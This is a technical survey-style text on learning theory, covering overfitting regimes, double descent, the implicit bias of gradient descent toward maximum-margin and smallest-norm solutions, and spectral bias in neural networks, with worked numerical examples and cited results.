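A model that interpolates noisy data fits the noise as well as the pattern. *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (2022) classifies this overfitting by how the expected error changes as the number of training examples grows. Overfitting is benign if the error approaches the best possible value, tempered if it settles at a higher but finite value, and catastrophic if it grows without limit or, in classification, becomes as bad as guessing.

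In the formula for least squares above the threshold, test error depends on how fast p grows with n. If p is always n + 2, training noise adds σ²n, which grows without limit, so the overfitting is catastrophic. If p is always 2n, the noise adds about σ², and the overfitting is tempered. If p grows as n², the noise term approaches zero, but the bias term approaches |β|², so the model learns almost nothing.

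Benign overfitting therefore needs less uniform inputs than these. In 2020, Peter Bartlett and colleagues found conditions that allow it in linear regression. Roughly, a few high-variance directions must carry the pattern, while a great many low-variance directions absorb the noise.

Tempered overfitting also occurs in a classifier that gives each new point the label of its nearest training example. Suppose 10% of labels are wrong at random. With enough data, the nearest example is almost identical to the new point, and their labels disagree whenever exactly one of the two is wrong. The test error is therefore 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18%, compared with 10% for the best possible classifier. *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* reports that deep networks used in practice also show tempered overfitting.

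All three categories require interpolation, so they have no direct counterpart where training can't reach zero loss. Least squares with p < n leaves an average training error of σ²(1 − p/n), so the model fits only part of the noise. Fitting that part can still raise test error as much as interpolating all of it. With 100 examples, fitting noise adds about σ² to the expected test error with either 50 or 200 weights, although the training error is 0.5σ² with 50 weights and zero with 200.

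Interpolation also makes the training error less informative about the expected error. Sterkenburg and colleagues note that if the best possible classifier has error rate q, any model with no training errors has an expected error at least q above its training error, however much data there is. Below the threshold this gap can vanish. For example, in least squares with a fixed number of weights and all the relevant inputs included, both errors approach σ² as n grows.

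The relevant boundary here is the fitting threshold rather than p = Qn. A classifier with 0.35 parameters per example that fits every random label has interpolated its training data, so one can ask whether its overfitting is benign. Some networks with more than enough parameters still don't reach zero training loss on large datasets, so the three categories of overfitting don't apply to them.

### Does the peak belong to the parameter count?

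In *A U-turn on Double Descent*, Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023) re-examined the 2019 experiments on methods other than neural networks. They argue that for several of these methods, the peak in test error results from how researchers add parameters.

The clearest case is decision trees, which divide the inputs into regions called leaves and make one prediction per leaf. The original experiment first increased the number of leaves in a single tree. A tree can't have more leaves than there are training examples, so the experiment then added parameters by averaging more and more full-sized trees. The error started to fall again exactly where the method changed. Adding leaves to a fixed number of trees gave an ordinary U-shaped or falling error curve, while adding trees with a fixed number of leaves only lowered the error. Curth and colleagues could move or remove the peak by switching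 earlier from adding leaves to adding trees.

In linear regression, the switch is less obvious and happens when the number of features p reaches the number of training examples n. Curth and colleagues prove that the smallest-norm fit with more than n features gives the same predictions as ordinary least squares on n combinations of those features. Up to n, each new feature adds a coefficient to fit. Beyond n, the number of fitted coefficients stays the same, and new features only improve the combinations. They moved the peak in test error away from p = n by fixing the number of combinations at other values, and produced several peaks by alternating between adding combinations and improving them.

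They also measured the effective number of parameters each model uses to predict on new inputs. This number stops growing beyond the threshold, and plotting the error against it turns the double descent back into a U-shaped curve.

This explains the peak, but anyone who adds features one at a time and takes the smallest-norm fit will still see it at p = n. The analysis covers trees, boosting and linear regression, but not deep learning, as Sterkenburg and colleagues point out. For neural networks, *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* offers a compatible explanation of the second descent, in which larger models reach a similar training loss but can be more compressible.

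### Peaks in the under-parameterised regime

If the peak depends on how the data constrain the weights, it should be possible to move it below p = n without changing how the model grows. Li and Sonthalia (2023), in *Least Squares Regression Can Exhibit Under-Parameterized Double Descent*, prove that this happens in two linear models. In the earlier linear-model studies they list, every peak was at or above the threshold.

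In the simpler model, a fraction π of the examples have ordinary Gaussian inputs, and the rest have inputs that are multiples of one fixed vector. Every target contains noise, and there is no penalty on the weights. With n examples and p weights, the expected error peaks at p = πn. For 1,000 examples and π = 0.6, the peak is at 600 weights, well inside the under-parameterised regime.

The 400 examples along the fixed vector constrain only one direction in weight space. The other directions depend on the remaining 600 examples, so near its peak the model behaves much like least squares with 600 examples. At p = 500 and σ² = 1, the limiting formula for large n gives an excess error of 3, whereas 1,000 fully Gaussian examples would give 1. The model doesn't interpolate at the peak, because one direction can't fit 400 independently noisy targets. Test error can therefore rise and then fall again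 without a perfect fit to the whole training set.

The other model has noise in its inputs and a penalty of μ² times the squared length of the weights. Its targets depend on one dominant direction in the inputs. With the number of weights fixed and the number of examples varying, the error has a local peak at

p/n = 1/(1 + μ²)

When μ = 1, test error peaks at two examples per weight. For a model with 1,000 weights, the peak is at 2,000 examples, and adding data just before that point makes the model's predictions worse.

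Li and Sonthalia attribute this peak to how the penalty changes the alignment between the targets and the main directions of variation in the data. When they replaced those directions with random ones, the peak moved into the over-parameterised regime. Changing only the amount of variation in each direction left the peak at p = n.

The same model weakens a common explanation of double descent, that the error peaks because the norm of the weights does. With n fixed at 1,000 and the number of weights p varying, the error peaks in the under-parameterised regime when the penalty is small (μ = 0.1). At larger penalties the norm of the weights still peaks below p = n, but the error no longer does, because the bias outweighs the effect of the noise. Li and Sonthalia say such peaks seem limited to special cases, and leave open whether they occur in deep networks.

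## Which solution training selects

Once a network is large enough to fit its training data perfectly, its test error depends on which perfect fit training reaches. Implicit bias, the tendency of training to favour some solutions over others, can matter only when training could reach several equally good solutions. Networks with fewer parameters usually have fewer such solutions.

The solution that training selects depends partly on the optimiser. Mirror descent is a family of training methods, each with its own convex function of the weights, called a potential. Varma and Hassibi (2025), in *Optimal Implicit Bias in Linear Regression*, explain that when a linear model has more weights than examples, mirror descent started at the minimum of the potential converges to the perfect fit with the smallest potential. Gradient descent is mirror descent with the squared length of the weight vector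 as its potential. In the earlier example with the single constraint w₁ + 2w₂ = 5, gradient descent starts at zero and converges to (1, 2). With the potential |w₁|¹⁰ + |w₂|¹⁰, mirror descent converges to about (1.58, 1.71). On the new input (2, −1), the two solutions give 0 and 1.46.

Varma and Hassibi also describe experiments on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 that has 11 million weights. The tenth-power potential gave better test accuracy than ordinary stochastic gradient descent, and a potential that favours sparse weights gave worse accuracy. With one weight and three examples, by contrast, all these methods reach the only minimum, 17/14.

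### Classifiers and the maximum margin

In classification, training can still select among solutions when there are fewer parameters than examples. The usual loss for labels of +1 and −1 is the logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−yf(x))), which is positive for every finite output. If a linear classifier can separate the data, multiplying its weights by ever larger numbers brings the loss towards zero. The loss therefore has no minimum, and the weights grow without limit during training. The predicted labels depend only on the direction of the weight vector.

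Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, prove that this direction converges to that of the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training example. This classifier's weight vector w is the shortest one that satisfies yᵢw·xᵢ ≥ 1 for every example. The result holds for any starting point if the steps are small enough.

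This happens because the logistic loss on a correctly classified example far from the boundary is close to e^(−yw·x), and its gradient shrinks at the same rate. As the weights grow, the examples nearest the boundary supply almost all of the gradient. The weight vector then approaches a positive combination of those examples (each multiplied by its label), which is the condition that identifies the maximum-margin classifier.

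Two positive examples with inputs (1, 0) and (0, 2) show how slowly this happens. The shortest vector with w₁ ≥ 1 and 2w₂ ≥ 1 is (1, ½), so the ratio w₂/w₁ should approach 0.5. If we use the pure exponential loss e^(−w₁) + e^(−2w₂), gradient flow from zero has an exact solution:

w₁ = ln(1 + t), w₂ = ½ ln(1 + 4t)

The ratio is 0.65 at t = 100 and still 0.55 at t = 1,000,000, although the loss has by then fallen to about 0.000001. Soudry and colleagues show that the loss generally falls like 1/t, while the distance from the maximum-margin direction falls only like 1/log t for almost all datasets. They suggest this slow convergence is why continued training can improve a classifier that already makes no training errors. They note that other optimisers, such as Adam, have a different bias.

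The theorem requires separable data but doesn't require more weights than examples. With 100 weights and 150 randomly labelled points, for example, the data are almost always separable, and gradient descent then tends towards the maximum-margin classifier.

Vardi describes a weaker result for homogeneous networks, in which multiplying every parameter by α multiplies the output by a fixed power of α. A ReLU network is homogeneous if it has no skip connections and no biases after the first hidden layer. If gradient flow brings the loss below a certain level, the loss then converges to zero and the parameters converge in direction to a stationary point of the margin problem, which is to find the shortest parameter vector with yᵢf(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example. This point may not even be a local optimum. Here too the condition is on the loss, not the parameter count, but only a network that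 can classify every training example correctly can meet it.

### When no classifier separates the data

Suppose that a model with one weight receives the input x = 1 four times, three times with label +1 and once with label −1. The total logistic loss is

3 ln(1 + e^(−w)) + ln(1 + e^w)

The derivative of the loss is (e^w − 3)/(1 + e^w), which is zero only at w = ln 3, or about 1.10. Gradient flow converges to this weight from every starting point. In logistic regression, e^w/(1 + e^w) is the predicted probability of a positive label, and at w = ln 3 it equals 3/4, the frequency of positive labels in the data. There is no margin to maximise, because no weight classifies all four examples correctly.

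A dataset can also combine this behaviour with unlimited growth. For example, we can add a second weight, give the four examples a second coordinate of zero, and include a fifth example with input (1, 1) and label +1. The second weight can then grow without limit, because it affects only the fifth example and increasing it always improves the fit there. At first the fifth example also pushes the first weight up, but its gradient fades as the second weight grows, and the first weight converges to ln 3.

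Ji and Telgarsky (2018) prove in *Risk and parameter convergence of logistic regression* that every dataset divides uniquely in this way. An example belongs to the separable part if some weight vector classifies it correctly and misclassifies no other example, though it may give others an output of exactly zero. The remaining examples span a subspace S, within which their loss has a unique finite minimiser v̄. The separable part has a maximum-margin direction ū in the space perpendicular to S. Gradient descent from zero approaches the ray v̄ + rū, with r growing like ln t. If the step size shrinks as one over the square root of the step number, the squared distance from v̄ within S is at most of order (ln t)²/√t after t steps. The bound for the squared error in the direction ū shrinks much more slowly, at order (ln ln t)/ln t.

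A dataset can be mixed only if some d of its inputs are linearly dependent. Suppose instead that every d inputs are linearly independent, and that some nonzero weight vector misclassifies nothing but gives an output of zero on a few examples. There must be fewer than d of these examples, and their inputs are independent, so a small change in the weights can give them all the right sign while keeping the rest correctly classified. The whole dataset is then separable. Real data often contain such dependence. In a spam filter that counts words, for instance, the weight of a rare word that appears only in spam will grow without limit.

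Without such coincidences, the training loss of a classifier with 100 weights has a single finite minimum on nearly all random labellings of 250 points. Gradient descent reaches that minimum from every starting point, so it does not select among solutions. For a linear classifier with a large number of weights d, the preference for a large margin therefore disappears when the number of randomly labelled examples n is near 2d, where the classes stop being linearly separable, and not at n = d.

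### ReLU networks and the smallest norm

Regression with a ReLU network is harder to analyse, and the most complete results assume perpendicular inputs of length 1. Suppose the network has no biases and a neuron has output weight a and input weights w. If this neuron alone fits a group of examples with positive labels and outputs zero on all the others, a|w| must equal the square root of the sum of the squared labels. The neuron adds a² + |w|² to the squared norm of the parameters, and for a fixed a|w| this sum is smallest when a = |w|.

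Under these conditions, fitting many examples with one neuron requires a smaller norm than dividing them among several. With 100 labels close to +1 and 100 close to −1, one neuron for each sign gives a squared norm of about 40, while a separate neuron for each example gives about 400. The perfect fit with the smallest norm always has one group for each sign.

Boursier, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion (2022), in *Gradient flow dynamics of shallow ReLU networks for square loss*, prove that gradient flow can lead to this solution. They exclude a few degenerate sets of labels and assume that the starting network contains a neuron with a positive output weight that is active on every example with a positive label, and a neuron with a negative output weight that is active on every example with a negative label. If the starting weights are small enough, gradient flow reaches zero loss. As their scale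 shrinks to zero, the endpoint approaches a perfect fit with the smallest norm.

The network must be very wide to satisfy the assumption about the two neurons. Because the inputs are perpendicular, the weighted sum that a neuron receives on one example changes only in response to the error on that example, and only while the neuron is active on it. A neuron that starts inactive on an example therefore stays inactive on it. A random neuron has the right output sign and is active on 100 particular examples with probability 2⁻¹⁰¹, so the network needs about 10³¹ neurons for a good chance of containing both. The width only makes it likely that the random starting weights include these two neurons, and a network with just those two would do equally well.

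Far fewer neurons are enough to fit the data. Dana and colleagues proved that a width of order log n is sufficient, and that it is also necessary when the inputs are perpendicular. Their theorem gives no information about the norm of the solution.

| Width m | Endpoint of gradient flow from small starting weights |
|---|---|
| 12 | Probably not a perfect fit, because some example has no suitable neuron |
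| 34 | A perfect fit, with probability at least 95% |
| One million | A perfect fit, but almost never the one with the smallest norm |
| About 10³¹ | The perfect fit with the smallest norm, with probability about 95% |

The third row follows from a theorem in *Favorability of Loss Landscape with Regularization Requires Both Large Overparametrization and Initialization* (Boursier, Bowditch and colleagues, 2025). The chance of reaching the smallest norm is at most m/2^(n\*), where m is the number of neurons and n\* is the number of positive or negative labels, whichever is larger. For a million neurons and n\* = 100, this is below 10⁻²⁴.

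Missing the minimum need not mean missing it by much. Town, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data*, follow the limit of very small starting weights when the width is between order log n and well below 2^(n/2). With n₊ positive and n₋ negative labels, they show that the solution very probably satisfies

½|θ|² ≤ 5(√n₊ + √n₋) max|yᵢ|

When all the labels are close to ±1, the minimum of ½|θ|² is about √n₊ + √n₋. The squared norm is then at most about five times the minimum, and both grow like √n.

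In the proof, a random neuron is active on about half of the examples, so the first neuron to grow fits about half of the labels of its sign, the next fits about half of the remainder, and so on. If there are 100 positive labels, each about 1, the neurons contribute √50 + √25 + √12.5 + …, or about 24, to ½|θ|², whereas a single neuron fitting all 100 would contribute 10.

Town and colleagues' bound describes how the norm scales on very large datasets. It requires log m to be much smaller than k^(1/8)/log k, where k is the smaller of n₊ and n₋. Even for k = 100 million, k^(1/8) is only 10. The bound also doesn't show how the norm falls as neurons are added, which remains an open problem.

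All these networks are over-parameterised. A set of n perpendicular inputs needs at least n dimensions, so even a single neuron has more weights than there are constraints. With 200 input dimensions, the network of a million neurons has 201 million parameters for 200 constraints, yet training almost never finds the solution with the smallest norm. The best-known selection result for ReLU regression therefore fails even for heavily over-parameterised networks. Its assumption of perpendicular inputs cannot hold when p < n.

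### Nearly perpendicular inputs

Real inputs are never exactly perpendicular, and for arbitrary inputs there may be no simple rule for which solution training selects. *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (Lai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 counterexample by Gal Vardi and Ohad Shamir with only one ReLU neuron and three examples in three dimensions. Lai and colleagues instead study random inputs whose dimension is high enough to make them nearly perpendicular. When all directions have equal variance, this dimension is at least of order n².

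The simplest network that Lai and colleagues study is one neuron with a fixed output weight of +1. It has more weights than examples, but it cannot fit negative labels because its output is never negative. At best, it fits every positive label exactly and outputs zero on the examples with negative labels. Many weight vectors achieve this, and they prove that gradient descent reaches one of them if the neuron starts active on every example and its initial outputs are small. With random starting signs, the neuron may start inactive on an example with a positive label, and it may then never fit that example.

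A single neuron is trained by gradient descent on two perpendicular inputs, (1, 0) with label 1 and (0, 1) with label −1, starting from weights (0.01, 0.01) with a step size of 0.5. The first step takes the second weight to 0.01 − 0.5 × 1.01 = −0.495. The neuron is then inactive on the second example, so this weight stops changing while the first converges to 1. Training therefore ends at (1, −0.495), whereas the smallest-norm solution is (1, 0). Under gradient flow the second weight would have stopped at zero, so the difference in this example is due entirely to the size of the first step.

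For random inputs with unit variance in each of d directions and labels of similar size, Lai and colleagues show that the distance between the trained solution and the smallest-norm solution is of order √(n₋/d). When the positive labels are close to 1, the smallest-norm weight vector is itself only about √(n₊/d) long. The distance therefore does not shrink relative to the size of the solution as d grows, although Lai and colleagues describe the two solutions as very close in high dimensions. On a fresh input from the same distribution, both solutions give outputs close to zero, so neither has learned much.

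A second neuron with output weight −1 lets the network fit every label. Gradient descent then fits the positive labels with one neuron and the negative labels with the other. It again ends near the smallest-norm solution without reaching it.

### Adding weight decay

An explicit penalty on the squared norm is known as weight decay when training uses gradient descent. As the penalty shrinks to zero, the networks that minimise the penalised loss approach perfect fits with the smallest norm. But Boursier and colleagues find in the 2025 paper that the penalty makes the best solution much harder to reach.

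The parameter space of a network with one hidden layer can be divided into regions in which each neuron is active on a fixed set of training examples. For n examples in d dimensions, the number of possible sets for a single neuron is Cover's count C(n, d), and the two possible signs of the output weight double the number of neuron types. With ten examples in three dimensions, this gives 2 × 2(1 + 9 + 36) = 184 types. The best network needs particular types, so a random region is likely to contain them only if the network has enough neurons to include most types.

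Boursier and colleagues prove that nearly every region contains a global minimum and no poor local minimum if the width exceeds the smaller of nᵈ and 2ⁿ by a logarithmic factor. Kedar Karhadkar and colleagues showed in 2024 that, without the penalty, a width of order n/d is enough to make regions with poor minima rare. Many networks fit the data perfectly, but few of them have the smallest norm. In experiments with random inputs, the share of regions containing a global minimum approached 100% once the width exceeded the number of neuron types. The theorem counts every region equally, but random starting weights land in some regions far more often than in others.

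On perpendicular inputs, the bound of m/2^(n\*) also applies to training with weight decay, whatever the scale of the starting weights, unless the penalty is very strong. This is again because the neurons needed for the best solution are almost never present at the start.

Small starting weights can prevent training from minimising the penalised loss, even in a network of unlimited width. Boursier and colleagues construct datasets with as many examples as input dimensions, in which a linear rule generates the labels. With small starting weights and an even smaller penalty, training very probably ends at a network equivalent to one ReLU neuron. A network whose neurons point in two different directions would have a lower penalised loss, so training has favoured few distinct neurons over a small norm.

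They tested this with 100 neurons and five input dimensions. From large starting weights, the hidden weights still varied in all five dimensions when the network first fitted the data, after about 1,000 passes through the training set. The penalty reduced this variation only after about ten million passes. From small starting weights, most of the variation disappeared within the first 1,000 passes, although the final norm could be larger. The solution whose weights vary least across dimensions may therefore not be the one with the smallest norm, and either could be called the "simplest".

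### Selection with too few parameters

In an under-parameterised network, several weight settings may produce the same unique best function. Reordering the hidden neurons leaves the function unchanged, as does reversing the signs of all of one neuron's weights in a tanh network. A tanh network with three hidden neurons therefore usually has 3! × 2³ = 48 weight settings for the same function. A ReLU network has infinitely many, because of the rescaling symmetry described earlier.

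Gradient flow still selects among these rescaled versions. In a ReLU network without biases, let D be the sum of the inputs on which a neuron is active, each weighted by the negative of its error. Up to a constant factor, the output weight a changes at the rate D·w and the input weights w at the rate aD, so a² and |w|² both change at the rate 2aD·w. Their difference therefore stays constant during training, as the 2022 paper by Boursier and colleagues shows. A neuron that starts with |a| = |w| keeps this equality, so it ends as the smallest-norm rescaling of the function it computes. Because the argument does not depend on the number of examples, the same selection occurs in under-parameterised networks, but it does not affect their predictions.

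Sometimes different functions achieve the same lowest training error. Consider one ReLU neuron without a bias, f(x) = aσ(wx), trained on the inputs −2, −1, 1 and 2 with targets 2, 1, 1 and 2. It has two parameters and must fit four points. The function σ(x) fits the positive inputs exactly and gives zero on the negative ones, while σ(−x) does the reverse. Each leaves a total squared error of 5, the lowest possible. The two functions disagree on every input except 0. If a starts positive, the starting sign of w determines which one gradient flow reaches.

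A small change in the targets breaks such ties. If we raise the two targets on the left by 1%, the best function is 1.01σ(−x), and if we lower them by 1%, it is σ(x). Exact ties are rare, since for almost every list of targets at most one list of outputs attains the lowest loss. But training can still end at either function. When the targets on the left are 1% higher, a run that starts with a positive w still ends at σ(x), which is now a local minimum with an error of 5.1 instead of 5.

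Christof (2020), in *On the Stability Properties and the Optimization Landscape of Training Problems*, proves that problems of this kind are unavoidable for a broad class of models, including networks with most common activations. The theorem assumes that the model can approximate every nonzero list of targets better than a constant output of zero. If the model still can't fit some lists exactly, some lists have more than one best approximation, and arbitrarily small changes in the targets can cause arbitrarily large changes in the set of best approximations. For ReLU networks, Christof also shows that poor local minima exist for a whole open set of target lists, not just for rare coincidences. A penalty on the weights doesn't generally remove them.

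Symmetry in the data can also produce exact ties in population loss. In the earlier case of three student neurons and five equal target neurons, the best copy-average arrangement averages three of the targets and copies the other two. There are ten ways to choose the three, which give ten different functions with the same loss.

When the data have enough structure, a network with fewer parameters than examples can still fit them perfectly in more than one way. The six-parameter network described earlier fits any number of examples whose inputs lie between 0 and 1 or between 3 and 4. Changing its first neuron to σ(x − 1.5), its second to σ(1.5 − h) and its output to 1 − g/1.5 gives another perfect fit. The two networks differ between these intervals: at x = 2, the first outputs 1/2 and the second 1/3. More examples from the same intervals cannot rule out either network, because both fit them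 all.

In other cases there is no best network to select. *Best k-layer neural network approximations* (2019) shows that, for networks with one hidden layer and ReLU, tanh or sigmoid activations, finite weights may approach the lowest possible loss without ever attaining it. Two tanh neurons, for example, can form

[tanh((1 + ε)x) − tanh(x)] / ε

Two tanh neurons without biases, with input weights 1 + ε and 1 and output weights 1/ε and −1/ε, compute (tanh((1 + ε)x) − tanh(x))/ε. As ε shrinks, this approaches the derivative of tanh(wx) with respect to w at w = 1, which is x(1 − tanh²x). If the targets come from that derivative and there are enough of them, two tanh neurons without biases can fit them as closely as desired but never exactly. The output weights grow without limit as the fit improves, so training that keeps lowering the loss towards zero cannot converge to finite weights.

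## The order in which a small network learns

Gradient descent removes some parts of the error much faster than others. This order is also an implicit bias, even when every run approaches the same best solution. Suppose that two equally large components of the error shrink like e^(−t) and e^(−0.01t). A run that stops at t = 5 has removed more than 99% of the first component but only about 5% of the second. An under-parameterised network can therefore have this kind of bias even if it never reaches zero loss.

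Networks usually learn the smooth components of a function first. In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) trained a six-layer ReLU network, 256 neurons wide, on 200 points of a curve made from ten sine waves with frequencies from 5 to 50. The network fitted the low frequencies first, even when the highest frequency had ten times the amplitude of the lowest. They named this tendency spectral bias. When they moved the trained parameters in random directions, the high frequencies degraded first.

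In another experiment, they added a wave to the labels of MNIST digits and measured the error against the clean labels of held-out images. A low-frequency wave raised this error throughout training. With a high-frequency wave, the error fell at first, then rose when the network began to fit the wave.

These networks had hundreds of thousands of parameters, far more than the 200 constraints in the curve-fitting task, so the experiments do not show whether under-parameterised networks learn in the same order.

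### Components that shrink independently

Let f\* be the rule that generates the targets, and let r(x) = f(x) − f\*(x) be the network's error at any input x, whether or not x is in the training set. If the loss is half the average squared error, gradient flow changes this error at the rate

dr(x)/dt = −(1/n)[κₜ(x, x₁)r(x₁) + … + κₜ(x, xₙ)r(xₙ)]

where κₜ is the neural tangent kernel at time t. This equation holds for a network of any size. It becomes much simpler in an ideal case with infinite width, where the kernel stays fixed at some κ, and infinite data, where the average over examples becomes an expectation over all inputs. Let K be the operator that turns a function g into the function

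(Kg)(x) = E[κ(x, s)g(s)]

with the expectation taken over inputs s. The ideal error then follows dr/dt = −Kr.

An eigenfunction of K is a function φ that K only rescales, so Kφ = λφ, where the number λ is its eigenvalue. If the error contains the component cφ, then dc/dt = −λc, so c shrinks like e^(−λt). The eigenfunctions are perpendicular, meaning that the product of any two averages to zero over the inputs. Each component therefore shrinks at its own rate, independently of the others.

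On a circle, the eigenfunctions can be worked out by hand. If the inputs are spread evenly around it and the random starting weights favour no direction, the kernel depends only on the angle u between two inputs, as some function h(u) with h(−u) = h(u). Applying K to the wave cos(kθ) means averaging h(u)cos(kθ − ku) over u. Since

cos(kθ − ku) = cos(kθ)cos(ku) + sin(kθ)sin(ku)

and the sine term averages to zero, the result is cos(kθ) multiplied by the average of h(u)cos(ku). The wave is therefore an eigenfunction, and that average is its eigenvalue. The same argument works for sin(kθ).

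Kalvankar's master's thesis, *Training Dynamics of Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026), calculates these eigenvalues for an infinitely wide ReLU network with one hidden layer. The last column of the table follows from the decay formula.

| Frequency k | Eigenvalue | Time until 1% of the component remains |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (a constant) | 0.554 | 8 |
| 1 | 0.351 | 13 |
| 2 | 0.0788 | 58 |
| 3 | 0.0113 | 409 |
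| 4 | 0.00856 | 538 |
| 10 | 0.00106 | 4,325 |

At high frequencies the eigenvalue is close to 1/(π²k²), so the learning time should grow like k². *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (2019) measured this time for four kinds of over-parameterised network, two of them deep, trained on 1,001 points of a circle. The measured time grew like k raised to a power between 1.94 and 2.15.

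The architecture can also prevent a network from learning a component at all. Kalvankar shows that without trainable biases in the hidden layer, every odd frequency from 3 upwards has an eigenvalue of exactly zero. In the 2019 experiments, a network without biases made no significant progress on odd frequencies in 1,800 training steps. More data would not help then. *Predictivity and Utility of Neural Surrogates of Multiscale PDEs* (2026) makes the same point about networks that imitate physical simulations, where fine detail often has eigenvalues close to zero.

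Sine waves are eigenfunctions here because the inputs are spread evenly. With uneven inputs the eigenfunctions change shape, and *Frequency Bias in Neural Networks for Input of Non-Uniform Density* (2020) shows that the time needed to learn a given frequency then depends on the local density of the inputs. Networks learn fine detail sooner where the data are dense. In general, spectral bias means that networks learn the eigenfunctions with the largest eigenvalues fastest. These are often smooth but need not be sine waves.

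### Damped deviations

A finite network's kernel differs from the ideal one at the start and changes during training. In their paper on under-parameterised networks, Bowman and Montúfar work out how much this matters for each component. Let r now be the list of training errors, let Gₜ be the matrix JJᵀ/n at time t, and let G be the corresponding fixed matrix for an infinitely wide network. Then

dr/dt = −Gₜr = −Gr + (G − Gₜ)r

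The first term on the right gives the ideal dynamics, and the second acts as a disturbance. Solving the equation gives

rₜ = e^(−Gt)r₀ + ∫₀ᵗ e^(−G(t−s))(G − Gₛ)rₛ ds

The integral adds up the disturbances from every earlier time s. Along an eigenvector of G with eigenvalue λ, the factor e^(−λ(t−s)) shrinks each disturbance between time s and time t. Bowman and Montúfar call this effect damped deviations. Only recent disturbances matter when λ is large, but disturbances accumulate for a long time when λ is small.

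Let D be the largest deviation of the kernel up to time t, measured as the greatest factor by which G − Gₛ can stretch a vector. Under gradient flow the training errors never exceed their starting size R (the root of their mean square), so the integral's contribution along the eigenvector is at most

DR(1 − e^(−λt))/λ

Suppose D is 0.005 and R is 1. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1, the actual error can differ from the ideal one by at most 0.005, however long training lasts. With eigenvalue 0.01, the bound is 0.32 at t = 100 and approaches 0.5 as training continues. The same deviation is therefore negligible for the first component but may change the second greatly.

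The identity doesn't require an invertible kernel matrix, so it also holds when p < n, but the bound is then informative along at most p eigenvectors of G. Gₜ has rank at most p, so its distance from G is at least G's (p + 1)th largest eigenvalue. D is therefore at least as large as the eigenvalue λ of every eigenvector after the first p. Along those eigenvectors, the bound allows a difference as large as everything the ideal dynamics would have learned.

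### From the training set to all inputs

Most earlier theorems on spectral bias covered only the errors at the training points. Bowman and Montúfar prove a version of the identity for the error function over all inputs, with K in place of G. The disturbance then has two sources. One is the difference between the finite network's kernel and the ideal kernel, which shrinks as the width grows. The other is the difference between an average over n examples and an expectation over all inputs.

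This second difference shrinks like 1/√n for a function chosen in advance. But the network's error function depends on the examples, because the network was trained on them. Bowman and Montúfar therefore prove uniform convergence over all the functions that the network could reach with parameters of limited size, which gives a bound of order √(p/n). This bound is small only when the number of examples, n, is much larger than the number of parameters, p.

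The theorem concerns a network with one hidden layer, trained by gradient flow on both layers until a stopping time T. Consider the part of the error made up of eigenfunctions with eigenvalues of at least λ. With high probability, its distance from the ideal dynamics at any time t up to T is at most (1 − e^(−λt))/λ multiplied by a quantity of order

(1 + t)√(d/m) + (1 + T)√(p/n)

This leaves out logarithmic factors and treats the size of the target as a constant. The width must also be at least of order dT². If m and n/p are large enough, an under-parameterised network therefore learns the leading eigenfunctions at nearly their ideal rates, on new inputs as well as on the training set.

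### The cost in neurons and examples

A corollary turns the theorem into a bound on the population loss. The network starts with cancelling pairs of neurons, and training stops after a time of order 1/λ, up to a logarithmic factor. The population loss is then at most 4ε, plus four times the average square of the part of the target with eigenvalues below λ. Ignoring constants and logarithms, this requires

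m of order d/(ελ⁴) and n of order p/(ελ⁴)

The fourth power arises because slow components need a training time of about 1/λ, which gives the kernel longer to drift, and because the damping bound contains another factor of 1/λ. The width must be large enough that the product of these two factors, 1/λ², is small compared with √(mε/d).

The eigenvalues for the circle show how quickly the requirements grow. They are only an illustration, because they come from a ReLU network and the theorem assumes a smooth activation. The next table uses d = 2 and ε = 0.01.

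| Highest frequency to learn | Width m | Parameters p | Examples n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13,000 | 53,000 | 340 million |
| 2 | 5 million | 21 million | 5 × 10¹³ |
| 3 | 12 billion | 50 billion | 3 × 10²⁰ |

Seven numbers are enough to specify any sum of waves with frequencies up to 3, but the corollary requires 50 billion parameters and about six billion training examples per parameter. These networks are small only compared with their training sets. As with the earlier convergence proofs, smaller networks may still behave the same way.

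The growth rates are more modest than one might expect from the numbers. Bowman and Montúfar note that when the target consists only of the leading eigenfunctions, the dependence on m and n is essentially the same as in Andrew Barron's classical 1994 result on approximation by neural networks.

### The same order in over-parameterised networks

For over-parameterised networks, Bowman and Montúfar use the identity to track the training errors alone. Each component of these errors shrinks at the rate set by its eigenvalue, to within a total error of ε, and the result holds for all time instead of up to a stopping time. The width must be of order

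dn⁵/(ε²μ⁴)

where μ is the smallest eigenvalue of nG. With 1,000 examples, the factor n⁵ alone is 10¹⁵. The requirement is so large because the kernel's deviation has to be small even compared with the slowest of n directions. In the under-parameterised theorem, by contrast, the width depends on the slowest component one wants to learn, and more examples do not call for more neurons.

An earlier analysis, *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning* (2019), also avoided tying the width to n. According to Bowman and Montúfar, it tracked only the training errors and needed a width of at least λ⁻¹⁴ or ε⁻⁶, whichever is larger.

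The proof required n to far exceed p, but the bias itself does not depend on this condition. *Spectral Bias Outside the Training Set for Deep Networks in the Kernel Regime* (Bowman and Montúfar, 2022) removes it by replacing p with the number of directions in which small parameter changes noticeably alter the function at the start of training. There are only a few such directions. The paper counts them using the eigenvalues of the Fisher information matrix, a p × p matrix that averages the products of the parameter gradients over all inputs. For a fixed accuracy and training time, the number of eigenvalues above the relevant scale stays nearly constant as the network widens, although p grows without limit.

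This second theorem covers deep networks, including convolutional and residual ones, and requires a width of order λ⁻⁸/ε² and a number of examples of order λ⁻⁶/ε². For frequency 1 on the circle, again with ε = 0.01, that means about 43 million neurons and 5 million examples. This is about 1/65 of the examples that the first theorem requires, but more than 3,000 times the width. A network with one hidden layer of that width has over 30 parameters per example, so the second theorem describes the same order of learning as the first, but with p > n instead of p < n.

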